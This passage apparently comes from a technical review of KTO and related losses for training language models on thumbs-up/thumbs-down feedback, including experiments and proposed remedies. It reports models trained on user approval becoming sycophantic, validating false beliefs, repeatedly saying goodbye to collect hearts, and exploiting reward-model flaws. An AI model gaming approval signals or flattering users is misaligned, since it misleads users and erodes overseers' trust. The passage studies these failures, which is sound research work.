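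### Turning up the weight on approval

Meta ran something closer to a controlled experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would attach a heart to a reply, which happens for only about 0.1% of replies. They then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The training again did not use KTO, and it included an explicit KL penalty.

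They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained for hearts. Han and colleagues say that hearts increased while helpfulness and safety were maintained, which understates a 16% drop in helpfulness. Some of that drop may have occurred because helpfulness had a smaller share of the total weight, not because the heart signal was harmful. Still, real users gave more hearts as helpfulness scores fell, and both changes were larger when training put more weight on hearts.

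People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye repeatedly, even to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. KTO with balanced class weights could also teach a model to say goodbye too often, because farewells had an above-average share of positive labels.

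Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, though some of their findings suggest it. The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals because users rarely give refusals positive feedback.

### What real thumbs reward

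Anthropic's data allow a more direct check on the assumption behind the simulated users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations by "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over value judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common mechanism for distorted beliefs was sycophantic validation.

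Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, because users who don't notice they have been misled remain satisfied. It was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgements, probably because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret.

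These ratings cover whole conversations and can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The raters are also self-selected. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had the potential for severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem. This is consistent with only a small minority being affected, but the 2% experiment suggests that a small minority may be enough to cause overoptimization.

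Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model of the kind used in training would favour disempowering replies, though they didn't train a model on thumbs ratings. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. Selecting from more answers didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much. Training directly on thumbs ratings may therefore be riskier than using a reward model trained on more carefully designed preferences, although this reward model did little to reduce disempowering replies.

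Sycophancy has sources other than users' approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares models after supervised fine-tuning with the same models after later training, and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. That conclusion applies to standard training pipelines, where preference training typically relies on annotators' comparisons, rather than to repeated training on users' thumbs. One team found sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, but a later test on OpenAI's base models didn't reproduce it. The political conversations in the KTO experiment are compatible with sycophancy coming from both earlier training and users' approval, because the starting model already agreed with its users a great deal and training on their approval made it agree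 more.

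## Which changes to the loss or the training reduce the damage?

Researchers have proposed remedies for each of KTO's main weaknesses: the missing finite optimum, the crude reference point, the lack of control over unlabelled outputs, and the use of old outputs that the current model might no longer produce. Most of their tests compare final scores, which doesn't show whether quality would fall with more training. The remedies also don't correct the labels, so if users reward flattery, a better loss will teach the model that preference more accurately.

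### Losses with a finite optimum

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, introduced BCO by treating thumbs as a classification problem. The implied reward predicts whether an output has a thumbs-up, and the loss on one example is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r-\delta)\big) \;\text{ if desirable}, \qquad -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta-r)\big) \;\text{ if undesirable.}$$

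The reference point δ lies halfway between the average implied rewards of the two classes, smoothed over recent batches. Jung and colleagues call this a reward shift and justify it by comparing BCO with DPO. For one desirable and one undesirable output to the same prompt, let a and b be the quantities inside the two logistic functions. The BCO losses add up to log(1 + e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾), while the DPO loss is log(1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾). BCO's total is always larger, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. For a given a + b, the sum of the two extra terms is smallest when a equals b, which happens when δ is at the midpoint.

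Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, proposed a squared loss instead. Their method, Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), gives each output a score q, which for thumbs would be 1 or 0, and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(q - V(x) - \tau r\big)^2$$

A second network learns V(x), a baseline for the prompt, and τ plays the role of beta. The loss is lowest when r equals (q − V)/τ. With τ at 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5, a thumbs-up output should end up 5 nats above the reference model. If it climbs past that point, DRO pushes it back down, whereas KTO would keep pushing it up.

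The formulas determine how far apart each loss would move two answers to the same prompt. The gaps below are in nats, with beta and τ both at 0.1:

| Thumbs-up rates of the two answers | KTO | BCO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | no limit | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 75% and 25% | no limit | 22 | 5 |
| 99% and 1% | no limit | 92 | 9.8 |
| 100% and 0% | no limit | no limit | 10 |

Feedback logs usually hold one label per output, so most outputs belong in the last row, where only DRO sets a limit. Random label errors also affect DRO predictably. If 20% of labels are flipped, its largest gap shrinks from 10 nats to 6. But DRO's squared loss gives the most weight to the examples it fits worst, so a single misclick can have a large effect, whereas KTO would give it less weight.

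DRO also has a problem with real feedback logs. If each prompt has only one labelled output, the baseline network could learn to predict every label by itself, and the loss would be zero with the model unchanged. DRO works only if the baseline can't memorise individual prompts and has to learn what similar prompts have in common.

### Letting the reference point fall

Jung and colleagues object to KTO's rule that the reference point can't go below zero. As the model learns, the average implied reward of the reference model's outputs has to fall. They argue that this limit prevents the fall, so the model stays too close to the reference model and learns too little. BCO lets its reference point, δ, go negative.

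The floor at zero has a benefit, however, because it lets the loss penalise a fall in both rewards. Of the two models described earlier, both trained on a thumbs-up for A and a thumbs-down for B, one moved most of the probability to A and the other to the unlabelled output C. At beta 1, a logarithmic loss with the reference point at zero is 0.25 for the A-heavy model and 3.14 for the C-heavy one. With the reward shift δ at the midpoint of the two rewards, the loss is 0.20 for both, because it then depends only on the gap between the rewards, as DPO's does.

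In a full dataset, δ is an average over many prompts. BCO therefore still penalises a decline in the probability of desirable outputs on a few prompts, but not a decline shared by most prompts. By this derivation, BCO protects less than KTO does against losing probability to unlabelled outputs. Jung and colleagues' comparisons measure win rates, which can't show whether probability moved to those outputs.

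### Tests against KTO

Jung and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, and used GPT-4o as the judge. KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but generally did worse than DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO. The logarithmic loss did worse than DPO when the reward shift δ was fixed at zero, so the shift seems to matter in practice.

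They also used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each answer has a helpfulness score. For BCO and KTO, they counted the top score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO beat it only on the smaller ones. These labels rate each answer separately, so they are closer to real feedback than labels made by splitting pairs, though every prompt still had two answers.

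The comparison may be unfair to KTO, because Jung and colleagues varied only the number of epochs between methods and kept all other settings the same. KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO, so a KTO model trained at a rate that suits DPO may have learned too little.

DRO also beat KTO in a test with more training. Richemond and colleagues trained T5 language models on UltraFeedback with each method and used PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 chose DRO's answers over KTO's 63.4% of the time at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. The smaller models trained for 40,000 steps of 32 examples each, or about five passes through the dataset's roughly 250,000 outputs.

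However, DRO used the numerical ratings, while KTO used only whether each rating was above the average of its batch, so the same output could be labeled thumbs-up in one batch and thumbs-down in another. DRO's advantage may come from the richer labels, and the experiment doesn't show how well DRO works with thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

Richemond and colleagues tried three values of beta for KTO. The trained model's win rate against the starting model was 63.5% at 0.1, 61.9% at 1 and 67.5% at 5. At a beta of 5, an example loses half its weight only 0.35 nats from the reference point. The highest beta worked best, which suggests that KTO benefits from strong saturation in a long run, although the win rate didn't rise steadily with beta and this is a single set of runs.

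### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

Suppose an assistant gets mostly thumbs-up for creative writing and mostly thumbs-down for tax questions. A model trained on these labels can reduce its loss by making anything that looks like a tax answer less likely, without learning what makes one bad. Jung and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in UltraFeedback when they kept only GPT-3.5's answers and counted only the top score as a thumbs-up. The chat tasks had a balanced mix of labels, while question answering had far fewer thumbs-up.

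An earlier version of the BCO paper corrects for this by reweighting the thumbs-down examples. A small classifier estimates from the prompt alone how likely a thumbs-up is, and each thumbs-down gets a weight equal to the odds of a thumbs-up. If tax questions get 20 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, each thumbs-down has a weight of 0.25, so the 80 thumbs-down together count as much as the 20 thumbs-up. The current version defines BCO without this step.

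The test is one of the few with truly unpaired labels, because each of its three datasets contained only one model's answers. KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model on two of the three. BCO always did better with the correction than without it. On GPT-3.5's answers, the StableLM model's win rate rose from 12.2% with the plain logarithmic loss to 13.8% with the reward shift, 14.8% with the prompt correction, and 16.2% with both.

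If the assistant really is bad at tax questions, the correction will reduce the weight of most of the thumbs-down labels that show this. A developer would have to decide whether the imbalance reflects the prompts or the quality of the answers.

### Keeping probability on good outputs

Saturation can prevent KTO from restoring a good answer that has become very unlikely. Adding ordinary supervised training on the desirable outputs would fix this, because its push doesn't weaken as an output becomes less likely. *SLIME* includes such a term with a coefficient of 0.1. KTO's push never exceeds 0.025 at a beta of 0.1, so a developer adding the term to KTO would probably need a smaller coefficient to keep it from outweighing the KTO loss. The term would also keep pushing up outputs that are already likely, which encourages copying, and it would pull a strong model towards weaker examples.

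*SLIME* also limits the suppression of rejected outputs by penalising very low probabilities for the word pieces they contain. With the default settings, the penalty is about 150 times as large for a piece with a probability of 1% as for one with 50%. The penalty preserves the grammar and phrasing that bad answers share with good ones, but it also preserves the mistakes. The paper reports better results than DPO and SimPO on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using paired data. The two terms described here don't require pairs, so they could be added to KTO, but the experiments don't test that.

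More precise labels can also keep KTO from suppressing good output. When a program fails its tests, KTO lowers the probability of the whole program, including the parts that work. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* adds a KTO loss for each function, with labels from automatically generated tests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this scored 11.5% higher than plain KTO, in relative terms, on the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The absolute gain was small because the starting model solved only 5.4% of those problems. When a language model supplied the function labels instead of tests, it marked too many functions as failing and the results got worse.

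None of these changes directly controls the probability of unlabelled outputs. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) does so with an explicit KL term. Its method, PMPO, raises the log probability of desirable outputs, lowers that of undesirable ones, and adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one. This direction is the reverse of the usual one, and it penalises the trained model for giving a low probability to any output that the reference model would produce.

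The earlier example with three outputs shows how the KL term works. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and B gets a thumbs-down. Without the KL term, one training step lowered A's probability to 0.17. With the term and β at 10, the best probabilities are 0.22, 0.11 and 0.67. A and C both gain, and C remains three times as likely as A. At β = 5, B's best probability is zero, and A and C keep the same ratio. Below 5, the objective has no finite optimum, because the reward for lowering B's log probability outweighs the penalty.

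Abdolmaleki and colleagues also needed a strong KL term in practice. On simulated control tasks, training on rejected actions alone worked only with β above about 1, and could quickly collapse without the KL term. Their robot-stacking experiment used truly unpaired labels, with one accepted or rejected action for each situation. Imitating all the recorded actions scored 24. Adding the accepted labels raised the score only to 26, while adding the rejected ones raised it to 77 and adding both raised it to 93. Negative labels can therefore help a lot if something preserves the rest of the model's behaviour.

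The language experiment with PMPO trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on its own answers. A reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and the top two were labeled accepted and the bottom two rejected. The model could learn from rejected answers alone when β was high enough. The labels were binary, but every prompt had both accepted and rejected answers. The paper doesn't compare PMPO with KTO.

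A KL term in PMPO's direction is much better at preserving familiar outputs than at excluding strange ones. Suppose a model moves 10% of its probability to a gibberish output that has probability e⁻⁶⁰ under the reference model. The penalty is only 0.1 nats in PMPO's direction, compared with 5.7 nats for the usual KL divergence. But the usual direction requires samples from the model being trained, which takes more compute.

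### Fresh outputs

Users rate answers from whichever model was deployed at the time. As training moves the model away from those answers, the labels become less informative about what it now produces. The obvious remedy is to label new outputs sampled from the current model.

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* samples eight attempts at each problem from the model it is about to train. For a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, adding solutions that the model hadn't written made the results worse. The smaller Qwen models did train on outside solutions, which a larger Qwen model had rewritten, so outside solutions may do less harm when they resemble the model's own outputs.

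Automated tests can label newly generated programs within seconds, but users take much longer to rate new answers. Training on new outputs also makes bad labels more dangerous, as the experiments with simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed.

Ethayarajh has since worked on getting the benefits of fresh sampling from old data. In *Humanline*, he and two colleagues argue that fresh samples help because they better match people's perception of what a model is likely to produce. If so, a developer could select existing examples to imitate this perception instead of generating new ones. They built versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) that do this. They report that these versions can match their online counterparts when trained on old data, and run up to six times faster. This is encouraging for final performance, but online methods can overoptimize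 too, so matching them doesn't establish that quality would last through longer training.

Importance sampling is another way to approximate fresh data using old data, by giving more weight to outputs that the current model is more likely to produce. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies it to the family of methods that includes DPO. Richemond and colleagues avoided it because the weights can vary enormously. Another proposal, chi-squared regularization, changes DPO's implied reward from log z to z + log z, where z is the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, so that large increases in probability are penalized far more. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that this may not be enough when the data doesn't come from the starting model. In their example with three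 possible answers, one unlucky comparison can make the model favour a poor answer, with a probability of at least 10% under DPO, IPO and, for small beta, the chi-squared method. Their own method gradually changes the labels of untrustworthy pairs and gained up to 13 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. All this work concerns paired comparisons, and none of it has been tested on KTO with unpaired labels.

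### Stopping at the best checkpoint

A developer can also leave the loss unchanged, save checkpoints during training, and keep the one whose answers an outside judge rates highest. Richemond and colleagues did this for both DRO and KTO, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and comparing each with the starting model. This form of early stopping works whatever causes the decline, if the judge can detect it. But it can't improve the best checkpoint, and a judge that favours flattery, as users do, will pick a flattering model.

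PMPO's language experiment shows why this precaution is still necessary with a KL term. The version trained on both accepted and rejected answers learned fastest, but partway through training it began to exploit flaws in the reward model, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to held-out prompts less often. The reference model was updated periodically, so the KL term did less to limit total drift. A fixed reference might have delayed the decline.

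The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, as Rafailov and colleagues found for paired losses. KTO's loss covers only labelled outputs, and at the default beta its value is nearly the same whether the model has moved probability to approved answers or to unrated ones. The loss also changes whenever the reference point moves. Computing it on held-out labels would help detect memorisation, but not harm that raters don't notice or that appears only in unlabelled outputs.

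Developers should save checkpoints frequently early in training, because quality under paired losses often peaked well before the end of the first epoch. Richemond and colleagues saved one every 2,000 steps, or 64,000 examples, which may be more than a small product's entire feedback log. Comparing many checkpoints, however, makes the best score misleading. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and a judge makes 1,000 independent comparisons for each, the one with the highest win rate will look about 3 percentage points better than it is. The developer therefore needs a second set of prompts to measure the chosen checkpoint's quality.
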